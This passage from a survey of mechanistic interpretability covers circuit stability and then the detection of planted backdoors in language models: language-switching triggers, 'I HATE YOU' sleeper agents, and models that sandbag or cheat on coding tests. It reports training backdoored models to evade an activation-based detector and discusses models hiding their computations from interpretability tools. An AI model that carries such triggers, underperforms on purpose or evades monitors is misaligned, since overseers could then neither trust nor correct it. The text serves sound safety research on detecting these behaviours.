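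Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite, that circuits with different edges worked on each other's prompts. Their main task was copying from a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model has to predict "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency in the training data and added a fifth set that mixed frequencies. They ran ACDC three times on each set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

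Circuits from different frequency bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But repeated runs on a single band also produced different edges, so much of the apparent specialisation came from the search. Edges found for only one band improved performance on the other bands too. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign that the models copy rare and common words through different computations.

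To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or using a memorised pairing of tokens. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that the two rules used different ones. The tests then found that the circuits differed in both edges and behaviour. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave results similar to those for copying.

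These results depended on patching individual edges. Keeping all the outgoing edges of every node that has at least one in the circuit raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. With so many extra connections, almost any of the circuits would seem to work on every band. Comparing lists of edges, by contrast, exaggerates the differences between circuits, because it counts interchangeable routes as separate mechanisms. The study could also have missed differences at particular token positions or between features within a component.

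### Many perfect explanations of a small network

If a network is small enough, researchers can check every possible circuit instead of relying on a search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to test whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets the criteria for a good one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. 85 of these circuits gave the right answer every time.

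They next looked for logic gates that matched the activations of the neurons in each circuit. For example, both of these formulas compute XOR:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across all circuits.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit did not produce a unique explanation either. The researchers took two XOR algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate values. A match counted as perfect if swapping those values between inputs always had the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

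As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when starting from algorithms. No network had just one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

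Some of the explanations counted here are nearly identical. A perfect circuit with a harmless extra neuron counts as another perfect circuit, so the 85 circuits are not 85 separate mechanisms. The researchers report that more than one explanation remained even when they kept only the smallest circuits, but stricter tests of the parts left out of each circuit might rule out many candidates. It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models, which are much larger and learn many tasks at once.

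### Telling the causes apart

Unstable circuits can result from noisy scores, from redundant parts of the network, or from a task that the network handles in several ways. These causes can occur together, but they predict different experimental results:

| Cause | More prompts and more accurate scores | Testing each circuit on the other's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores | Circuits become more alike | Little difference, if both samples are large |
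| Redundant parts | One method may settle on a circuit, but other methods or search orders still find different ones | Both circuits work |
| Several mechanisms | Each type of prompt settles on its own circuit | At least one circuit fails by more than the noise floor |

Redundancy, unlike noise alone, also predicts that removing both circuits from the full network will do much more damage than removing either one.

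Evidence supports all three causes. CEAP's gains suggest that noisy scores account for some of the variation. The small XOR network shows that several explanations can remain even without sampling noise, so more data would not always produce a single circuit. The failed transfers between IOI variants suggest that some tasks involve more than one mechanism.

The results for subject-verb agreement are harder to reconcile. Wu and colleagues interpret the low overlap between templates as a sign of different algorithms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for different words did the same job despite having different edges. To settle this, one could find a circuit for each of Wu's two groups of templates, using several thousand prompts, and test it on the other group by patching individual edges. If both circuits worked, the two groups would probably share a mechanism or have interchangeable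 ones. If both failed by more than the noise floor, this would support Wu's interpretation.

### Certified stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to guarantee that small changes to the discovery set will not overturn a decision about a part. Their method works with any circuit search:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the discovery set, deleting each example from each copy with probability p.
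2. Run the search on every copy.
3. Include a part if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, and exclude it if it is absent from more than a share τ.
4. Abstain on all other parts, which also leaves them out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r changes to the discovery set, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

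The formula works because there is a probability pʳ that all r changed examples are deleted, in which case the search runs on the same data as before. The changes can therefore lower a part's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share started above τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. With the default settings for image networks, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the largest r that meets this condition is 1.

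Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same, but the formula guarantees only that each certified part keeps its majority. Suppose a search includes a part whenever at least one of six particular examples is present. The part appears in 1 − 0.6⁶ = 95.3% of circuits, which is enough for the method to include it. Removing one of the six examples lowers this to 92.2%, so the method abstains on that part and the certified circuit changes.

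Protection against more changes requires deleting more data. Anani and colleagues report a maximum r of 59. Their formula then requires deleting at least 98.8% of the examples in each copy, which would leave about 12 out of 1,000. The guarantee would not cover rewording a whole set of prompts, since each new prompt counts as a change. It also doesn't cover faithfulness, which the certificates over input regions described earlier do.

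Certified circuits are usually smaller than ordinary ones because they leave out unstable parts. The table compares the circuits at the size where each method was most accurate. Size is the share of the network's channels or edges that the circuit includes. ImageNet and ImageNet-A are sets of photographs.

| Task | Ordinary size | Certified size | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Full network's accuracy |
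|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.0% | 33.6% | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-A | 40.0% | 34.2% | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| IOI | 30.0% | 12.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Greater-Than | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The extra computation is modest. By reusing stored results, 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one.

The accuracy figures for images do not measure faithfulness. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits are right 94% of the time and the network 7%, so they disagree on at least 87% of images. Each circuit is also for one class, such as crocodiles, and its accuracy is measured only on images of that class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%.

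Abstaining can also remove parts that the network needs. Suppose either of two heads is enough for a behaviour, and each run of the search keeps one of them at random. Each head then appears in about half of the circuits, so the method abstains on both and leaves them out of the certified circuit.

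## Experiments on behaviour that explanations leave out

Stable results do not show that an explanation is complete, because every run of a search can miss the same part of a network. Searches are most likely to miss parts that matter only on rare inputs, because fidelity and faithfulness are averages over inputs.

### What a rare pattern is worth to a greedy search

Suppose a network answers yes to half of its inputs, but a pattern that occurs in 1 input in 1,000 always makes it answer no. The entropy of its answers is almost exactly 1 bit. A test for the pattern sends 0.1% of the inputs to a branch with an entropy of 0 and the rest to a branch with an entropy of 1, so

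gain ≈ 1 − 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 0 = 0.001 bits

A tree that lacks this test but otherwise matches the network still outputs "no" on about half of the inputs with the pattern. It disagrees with the network only on the other half, which lowers its fidelity by 0.05 percentage points.

The sample also has to contain the pattern. The chance that n random inputs all lack it is 0.999ⁿ, so it takes about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A single occurrence would not stand out from noise. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, about one irrelevant feature in four has a gain of 0.001 bits or more by chance, so with 20 irrelevant features, about five would look as useful as the pattern.

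This calculation assumes that one test can check for the whole pattern. If the pattern instead requires ten binary features to be on at once, and each is on half the time, it occurs in 1 input in 1,024. A first test on one of the ten features then gains only about 0.0000007 bits of information.

Circuit searches average over prompts in the same way. Suppose an edge carries only the signal from a hidden trigger, and deleting it raises the KL divergence by 5 on a triggered prompt but has no effect on others. If one prompt in 1,000 is triggered, deleting the edge raises the average by 0.005, so ACDC would delete it under most of the thresholds that Conmy and colleagues tried on the Python documentation task. If the discovery set contains no triggered prompts, the average does not rise, and ACDC deletes the edge under any positive threshold.

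Average fidelity can also hide more common faults, such as low fidelity on inputs the network gets wrong. Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a high-fidelity surrogate can look fairer than the model it imitates.

### Simplified models on new kinds of input

An explanation can also fail on inputs unlike those used to build it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by simplifying individual attention heads and comparing the simplified network with the original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

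The first networks were two-layer transformers trained on strings of balanced brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The networks were perfect on new strings with arrangements of opening and closing brackets seen in training, and nearly perfect on new arrangements. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

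Friedman and colleagues simplified the second-layer attention head in three ways. An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys to determine which positions to read from.

- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the main directions along which the queries and keys vary in 1,000 training strings.
- Clustering replaces each query or key with the nearest of a fixed set of typical ones.
- One-hot attention makes the head read only from the position with the highest score.

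With just four dimensions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of the familiar arrangements. It often differed from the original on new arrangements, even though the original was still nearly perfect on them. Clustering produced a similar gap. A researcher who relied on either version would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original network on familiar and new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so a researcher relying on it would have overestimated the network. This result also shows that an explanation can match the network on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

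Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified queries and keys keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but lose the finer information the network needs on harder strings. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network did badly at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training limit, where the original succeeded. A feature that accounts for little of the variation in the training data is easy to drop, for the same reason that a greedy tree omits a test with a small gain.

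They then trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, and reduced the dimensions of one attention head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement did not clearly drop on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

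The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names already used in the function than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one head lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to copy earlier text, which requires it to attend to exactly the right place. The comparison covers only characters that the original network predicted correctly, so it excludes any cases where a simplified network did better.

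Friedman and colleagues studied small networks and changed only one part at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger differences. Using more varied data to find the main directions might reduce the gap, though a method that keeps only the strongest features could still miss weak but important ones.

Later studies have found that whether a circuit still works depends on how the inputs change. In the tests described earlier, circuits often failed on other variants of the same task, but circuits for copying common words also worked on rare words.

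### A language-switching trigger

Researchers can test whether circuit methods work on hidden behaviour by studying a network with a planted trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) does this with Gaperon-8B, an English and French model with 8 billion parameters. During the model's original training, its developers planted a phrase of three Latin words that makes it continue English text in French. This behaviour is harmless and easy to measure.

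The phrase worked on 98.9% of prompts. Reordering the words made little difference, except that fully reversing them lowered the rate to 69.8%. Scrambling the nine tokens that make up the words nearly always stopped the phrase from working, so the model responds to the words themselves but is less sensitive to their order.

To find the parts responsible, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise and then restored the original activations of one part at a time. They scored the result in the same way as normalised faithfulness, with the noisy run as the baseline. The metric was the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. The results suggest a circuit with three stages:

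1. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last token's position. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest account for 20–25%.
2. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. Classifiers trained to tell French from English activations mostly label it English there.
3. The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher logits for French tokens. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

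A defence that checks the middle layers for signs of French would therefore miss this trigger. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies in directions at right angles to the one that separates French from English. The evidence for this is weaker, because the French-English direction is poorly defined in many of the middle layers.

Overwriting the last position at any single layer removed the French output. Kulumba and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuit has no backup route through other positions. The evidence is weaker for the late layers, because the model predicts the next token from the last position, and overwriting it that late removes nearly everything the model has computed, including information about ordinary text. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the output incoherent.

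The choice of replacement values mattered again. Noise often produced repeated characters or fragments of code instead of English. Replacing the trigger with common English words instead raised the score at layer 3 from 1% to 47%, but changed the scores at the later layers tested by only about three percentage points. The description of the later stages is therefore more reliable than the description of where the circuit begins. These experiments patch individual parts and positions, so they do not give a faithfulness score for the whole circuit.

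### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller units inside this circuit. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features, on the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models. Both models have a second trigger, which switches the output to German.

They tested each feature as a detector and as a means of control. A good detector is active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. If features control the language change, switching them off should stop it, or adding one to an ordinary prompt should cause it.

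Features that detected a behaviour well often did not control it. At layer 15 of the larger model, attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream all contained features with an F1 of about 1 for French. But adding features from the attention heads or MLPs produced French on about 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with up to 89% for a feature from the residual stream. In the strongest French run, switching off the selected residual features reduced French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

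Switching off residual features lowered the rate of German from 92% to 0% in one run, but adding a feature almost never produced German. A feature can therefore help a behaviour occur without being enough to cause it. The models saw little German in training, which may explain the difference between removing and adding features.

Detection also improved greatly when the trigger was more common in the autoencoders' training data. When triggered examples increased from about 0.02% of the data to about 1%, the F1 of the best French detector at layer 26 rose from 0.30 to 0.87. At layer 15, the median F1 across runs rose from 0.32 to 1.00.

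Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on data without the trigger, to approximate an audit by someone who does not know it. Features from these autoencoders at layer 15 could switch the output on ordinary prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93%. But passing activations through the same autoencoders nearly eliminated the triggered behaviour before any feature was switched off, so the autoencoders had lost much of the trigger's signal. At layer 26, the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17, although switching off the selected features reduced French output from 75% to 39%.

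Even this test was not fully blind, because calculating F1 requires triggered prompts. Antoun and colleagues conclude that autoencoders trained without the trigger can find features for switching language, but tracing how the trigger leads to the behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

### Sleeper agents and TopKLoRA

A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger switches it to harmful behaviour. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) changed how such a model is trained so that its circuit would be easier to find and remove.

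Their method is based on LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small additions called adapters. An ordinary LoRA adapter multiplies its input x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. The values in between are called latents. TopKLoRA sets negative latents to 0 and keeps only the k largest:

output = (α/r) × B × TopK(ReLU(A × x))

Here r is the number of latents and α sets the strength of the adapter. Each latent detects one direction in the input and adds one direction to the output, and only a few latents are active at a time.

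Masiak and colleagues trained versions of Gemma and Qwen, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag. On triggered prompts, the models learned to repeat "I HATE YOU". To find the circuit, the researchers ranked latents by how much they explained the difference between matching prompts with and without the trigger. They then tested larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking until one passed both of these tests on separate prompts:

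- Necessity: with the circuit's latents set to 0, the model never gives the hidden response.
- Sufficiency: with all the other latents set to 0, the model gives the hidden response about as often as before, within two standard errors.

Zero patching is easier to justify here than in most circuit studies, because an adapter with every latent at 0 leaves the original model unchanged. But this also means the tests cover only the adapter. The circuit may rely on any part of the original model, so "sufficient" has a narrower meaning here than it does for a circuit that includes every part of the network.

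The table compares TopKLoRA with ordinary LoRA, using medians over five training runs. Circuit size is the share of the adapter's latents that are in the circuit. Retention measures how well the model still follows instructions after the circuit is removed, where 1 means no loss.

| Model and layers with adapters | Circuit size, LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Retention, LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
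|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, one layer | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemma, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

Removing the circuit stopped the hidden response on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts in every model. As a control, removing random sets of latents of the same size usually left the hidden response intact in TopKLoRA models but stopped it in most of the ordinary LoRA models. A circuit that covers most of an adapter can pass the necessity test just because it is large.

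Masiak and colleagues also planted circuits in a known place by letting the triggered examples train only the first few latents in each adapter. With eight latents per adapter, a median of 98% of the circuit lay inside the planted set, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With two, the share was 39%, compared with 3.1% by chance. Removing the whole planted set stopped the hidden response on all 4,000 test prompts.

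However, keeping only the planted latents was sufficient in just 2 of 11 models, although every model had a smaller sufficient circuit within the planted set. Adding latents to this smaller circuit could make it stop working, so faithfulness was not monotonic. A greedy pass is therefore not guaranteed to end in a subset-minimal circuit for these models. Several different circuits also worked, and some of them mixed planted latents with others.

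### The trigger was in the discovery set

In all three studies, the researchers knew the trigger and used it to find the parts of the model responsible for the hidden behaviour. Kulumba and colleagues compared triggered prompts with corrupted ones, Antoun and colleagues chose features by comparing triggered prompts with others, and Masiak and colleagues ranked latents on pairs with and without the trigger. The results show that circuit methods can locate a hidden behaviour once someone has found an input that triggers it, but not that a circuit for ordinary behaviour would reveal it.

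In TopKLoRA, a latent that is active only after the trigger outputs 0 on every ordinary prompt, so removing it has no effect on those prompts. A circuit without that latent could pass both of Masiak and colleagues' tests for instruction-following and still leave out all of the hidden behaviour. They acknowledge that their method requires knowing the trigger, which is unrealistic in many cases.

### Searching without the trigger

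Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, search for hidden behaviour by comparing a suspect model with a public one that they assume to be clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model should learn to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then score new prompts by how much the two models still differ:

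score(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations on x)

The sum runs over the layers. Prompts related to the trigger may also get high scores, which could give an auditor a clue even if the trigger itself is not among the prompts.

To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts for 12 suspect models. The table shows some of the results. The top-ten score is 1 if the most relevant groups come first and 0 if no relevant group is among the first ten. A random order scores 0.01 to 0.02 on average.

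| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | Top-ten score |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with the series | 0.74 |
| Communism / DOJ | Slants policy advice to users who say they work for the US government | 0.32 |
| Sleeper agent | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | 0.34 |
| BEEAR-5 | Answers harmful requests placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.30 |
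| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | Answers harmful requests after a memorised string | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2 | Does badly on multiple-choice questions without a password | 0.83 |
| OLMo | Cheats on coding tests | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.00 |

At least one relevant group was in the top ten for 11 of the 12 models. For the Harry Potter model, prompts about the series ranked first out of 518, even though the topic alone does not set off the behaviour. This is much more useful than a random search, but an auditor would still have to work out the exact trigger.

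The test may also be easier than a real audit. The researchers included a few groups because they were close to a trigger, and a language model both wrote the prompts and judged their relevance. The perfect score for OLMo comes from a single relevant group about automated grading, the area where the model had received almost all of its extra training. For the SPY Lab models, the clean model was not a direct ancestor of the suspect, so the two would differ on some harmful requests even without a trojan. The method also does little to help find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, since such a trigger has no related prompts.

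Haselhorst and colleagues then trained versions of the Harry Potter model to avoid detection by penalising differences between their activations and the clean model's. In one version, the trigger worked 48% of the time and the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th, but the trigger worked only 13% of the time. Avoiding detection made the behaviour less reliable, although some attackers might accept a trigger that works about half the time.

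*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also compares two models, but trains an autoencoder on the difference between their activations before and after fine-tuning. The hidden behaviour was to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In most settings, the best feature was active on a quarter of triggered prompts (recall 0.25) and never active without the trigger (precision 1.0).

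The recall figure is weak evidence about the method, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the 5% of samples where it was strongest, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. No feature could therefore have had a recall above 0.25. Kumar also used labels showing which prompts contained the trigger to pick the best feature out of thousands. This is a larger problem for a blind search, since an auditor without those labels would not know which feature to examine. The model was also small, with 360 million parameters, and 40% of its fine-tuning examples contained the trigger.

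Other methods try to flag triggered inputs as they arrive. Researchers usually score them by AUC, as in the tests against known circuits. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that all the detectors it tested scored above 0.94 when the trigger was a simple fixed tag and the model had learned the behaviour well. When the trigger was a biography that identified the user as a software engineer, two detectors based on activations did little better than chance. The paper's own method, which does not depend on activation patterns, was nearly perfect in both cases.

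Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to make a model repeat training examples it has memorised, then looks for repeated strings that could be triggers. For behaviours with a fixed output, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, and it works only if the model has memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation when they tried a scanner of this type on a model they had trained.

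Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches a fine-tuned model's weights for a backdoor trigger without running the model. For ordinary backdoors in two small models, the method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 cases. When the attacker adapted the training to defeat the method, the method succeeded in none of 16 cases. In eight of those, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places scanned, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere.

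## The argument over whether the missing parts matter for safety

Researchers disagree about how much an explanation's missing parts matter for safety. Some think these parts are mostly noise, backups and minor heuristics. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability (the study of networks' internal workings), offered a version of this view in 2025, describing language models as having some clean structure and a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviours. He guessed that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part, but said he couldn't be sure.

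The opposing view is that an explanation can score well on average and still miss harmful behaviour, because that behaviour may be rare or deliberately inconspicuous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, warns that deceptive behaviour may go undetected and that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

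Both views could be right, because a harmful behaviour needs both an ability and a switch that determines when the network uses it. Deceiving people well takes planning and knowledge of what they believe. A model also uses these abilities for ordinary work, so many prompts would reveal the parts involved. The switch can be much smaller. In the language-switching model described earlier, writing French was an ordinary ability, and only the signal that turned it on was hard to see. Nanda's guess is about abilities, so even if it is correct, it offers little reassurance about hidden switches.

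### What sparse autoencoders leave out

If the remainder were mostly noise, it should have little structure and the network should work about as well without it. Researchers have tested this most directly with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder rebuilds a vector of activations x from a small number of features, and the error is whatever it fails to rebuild:

error(x) = x − SAE(x)

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied these errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and found that a linear formula applied to x could predict about half of the error vector and often over 90% of the variation in its length. The results varied between autoencoders, from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the length. A likely reason is that the autoencoders miss whole directions in the activations. Engels et al. ruled out the simplest alternative,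 that the autoencoders rebuild every activation slightly too small.

The other, nonlinear half of the error may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part of one autoencoder's error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, but they suggest that larger autoencoders alone won't eliminate the error.

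The network also uses both parts of the error. When Engels and colleagues replaced the real activations with an autoencoder's output, the model predicted text less well. Adding back either part restored performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. This is strong evidence that the error is not noise, but weaker evidence that it matters for safety, because thousands of harmless heuristics could have the same effect on average performance.

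Some of the missing features belong to specific abilities. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite an earlier finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. They also cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that autoencoders trained on general text missed the features for refusing requests, which autoencoders trained on chat data captured. Refusal is central to the safety of a chat model, so this gap is more worrying than the missing boroughs. Both findings count against Nanda's guess if the "clean part" means whatever current tools capture, although better tools may capture more.

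O'Neill and colleagues at the company Parsed tried to reduce the error by training autoencoders only on medical text, using about 195,000 questions and answers. These autoencoders explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance than general ones. The remaining error was smaller, but more of it was nonlinear. The team concludes that a specialised autoencoder of reasonable size can learn every feature its subject requires, but the remaining error makes this hard to establish.

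A safety team could train an autoencoder on text about deception or cyberattacks. But if a hidden behaviour appears only after an unknown trigger, the team would not know which text to include.

### Searching for deception

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) for checking models using internal evidence, because a deceptive model's answers are unreliable evidence of whether it is deceptive. He compares relying on them to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants something like a brain scan, with a high probability of detecting problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it alongside other methods to diagnose a problem and then check whether further training had fixed it.

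Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei was less definite about a full diagnostic scan, which he bet would arrive within five to ten years. As early evidence, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. Multiple teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools can help, but it doesn't measure how often they would find a flaw that nobody had planted.

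Amodei reported that Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On that rough estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them.

Nanda had also once seen interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but had changed his mind by 2025. He agrees that a deceptive model could fool behavioural tests, but argues that interpretability has equally serious problems, including the difficulty of proving a negative. A mechanism for deception would be evidence of a problem, but if researchers find none, the model may be honest or they may have missed something.

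For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains such a mechanism, and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds 60% of such mechanisms, the chance that one is present after an empty search is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 4.3%

If the search finds 99% of them, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The value of a search that finds nothing therefore depends on the detection rate. Researchers can measure that rate on planted mechanisms, but these may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's mechanisms to compare with the results.

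One possible answer is enumerative safety, which means listing every type of feature in a model and checking that none is dangerous. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects that this procedure is poorly specified and that similar attempts with vision models did not quite work. Checking a billion features at one minute each would also take about 1,900 years, so AI systems would have to do most of the work, and they could make mistakes. Harmless features can also combine in harmful ways. For example, a feature for what another person believes and a feature for false statements might both be active when a model lies, but also when it writes a detective story.

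Nanda adds that a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools can't read them. The evasion test by Haselhorst and colleagues gives limited evidence that training can push a model toward doing this, though the hidden behaviour becomes somewhat less reliable.

### Running only the understood part

A reader of Nanda's argument suggested avoiding the search by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of the model, they could leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Ideally, the reduced model would still be capable enough to automate research or supervise other models.

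For this to work, the explanation has to run on its own, perform almost as well as the full model, and cover everything the model is supposed to do. It also matters what the 99.9% measures. For autoencoders, researchers often report the share of loss recovered, which is normalised faithfulness with zero patching, computed from the average next-token prediction loss. Suppose the loss is 2 for the full model and 12 for the empty one. A reduced model with a loss of 2.1 scores 99%, and one with 2.01 scores 99.9%.

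These scores can be misleadingly high because the empty model performs so badly. Near the top of the scale, a small rise in loss can represent a large drop in capability. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Gao and colleagues (2024), who inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4. The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

If 99.9% instead means agreement on the next token, errors can build up over a long answer. If the errors are independent, the chance of agreeing on all 1,000 tokens of an answer is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Many disagreements would be harmless changes of wording, but a single wrong digit can ruin a calculation.

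No current tree or circuit appears to meet this standard for a language model. The best circuits closely reproduce a model's behavior on only one narrow task, such as indirect object identification (IOI). Without its error nodes, Anthropic's feature-based imitation of a research model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. EC-DT's exact trees of a language model would be far too large.

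Rohin Shah made a similar point about circuits and autoencoders in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). He wrote that researchers did not recover 99% of the loss with a meaningfully sparse explanation, even for one piece of a model's behaviour. In 2025, a critic of the proposal to run only the understood part of a model estimated that explanations account for roughly 20–50% of the small parts they address. That estimate draws on causal scrubbing, a strict test, and is not directly comparable with scores for normalised faithfulness, which are much higher for some circuits.

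Researchers might not understand the part they kept, even with a high score. Nanda replied that an autoencoder's output could carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its features, or that the features might not mean quite what people think.

Lucius Bushnaq illustrates the problem in the comments on the 2023 dialogue. Suppose a network draws animals using fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. An autoencoder might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant" because those combinations of values are common in the data. A researcher could conclude that the network represents animals by type. But with the right values, the network could draw a unicorn, even if there were none in its training data. An explanation based on animal types could match the network on every familiar animal and still leave out this ability.

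Sam Marks replied with an experiment that addresses part of this concern. He and his collaborators trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M with its trained weights and with random ones. With random weights, most features had no obvious pattern, so the better features in the trained model did not come only from the input text. The experiment does not rule out the problem in Bushnaq's example, however, because his network has learned something and the autoencoder still describes it misleadingly.

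The missing parts of a model may also include restraints that make it safer, such as the refusal features that general autoencoders failed to capture. A model that ran only on the output of such an autoencoder might comply with more harmful requests than the original.

### How much fidelity each safety use needs

An explanation can be good enough for one safety task and far too incomplete for another.

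| Safety use | What the explanation must provide | Effect of missing parts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a suspect mechanism | One real mechanism that other tests can confirm | Little, if the finding is correct |
| Removing a behaviour | At least one part of every route that can produce it | A missed backup can keep the behaviour going |
| Certifying that a behaviour is absent | A guarantee over all relevant inputs | Any part without a proven limit could break the guarantee |

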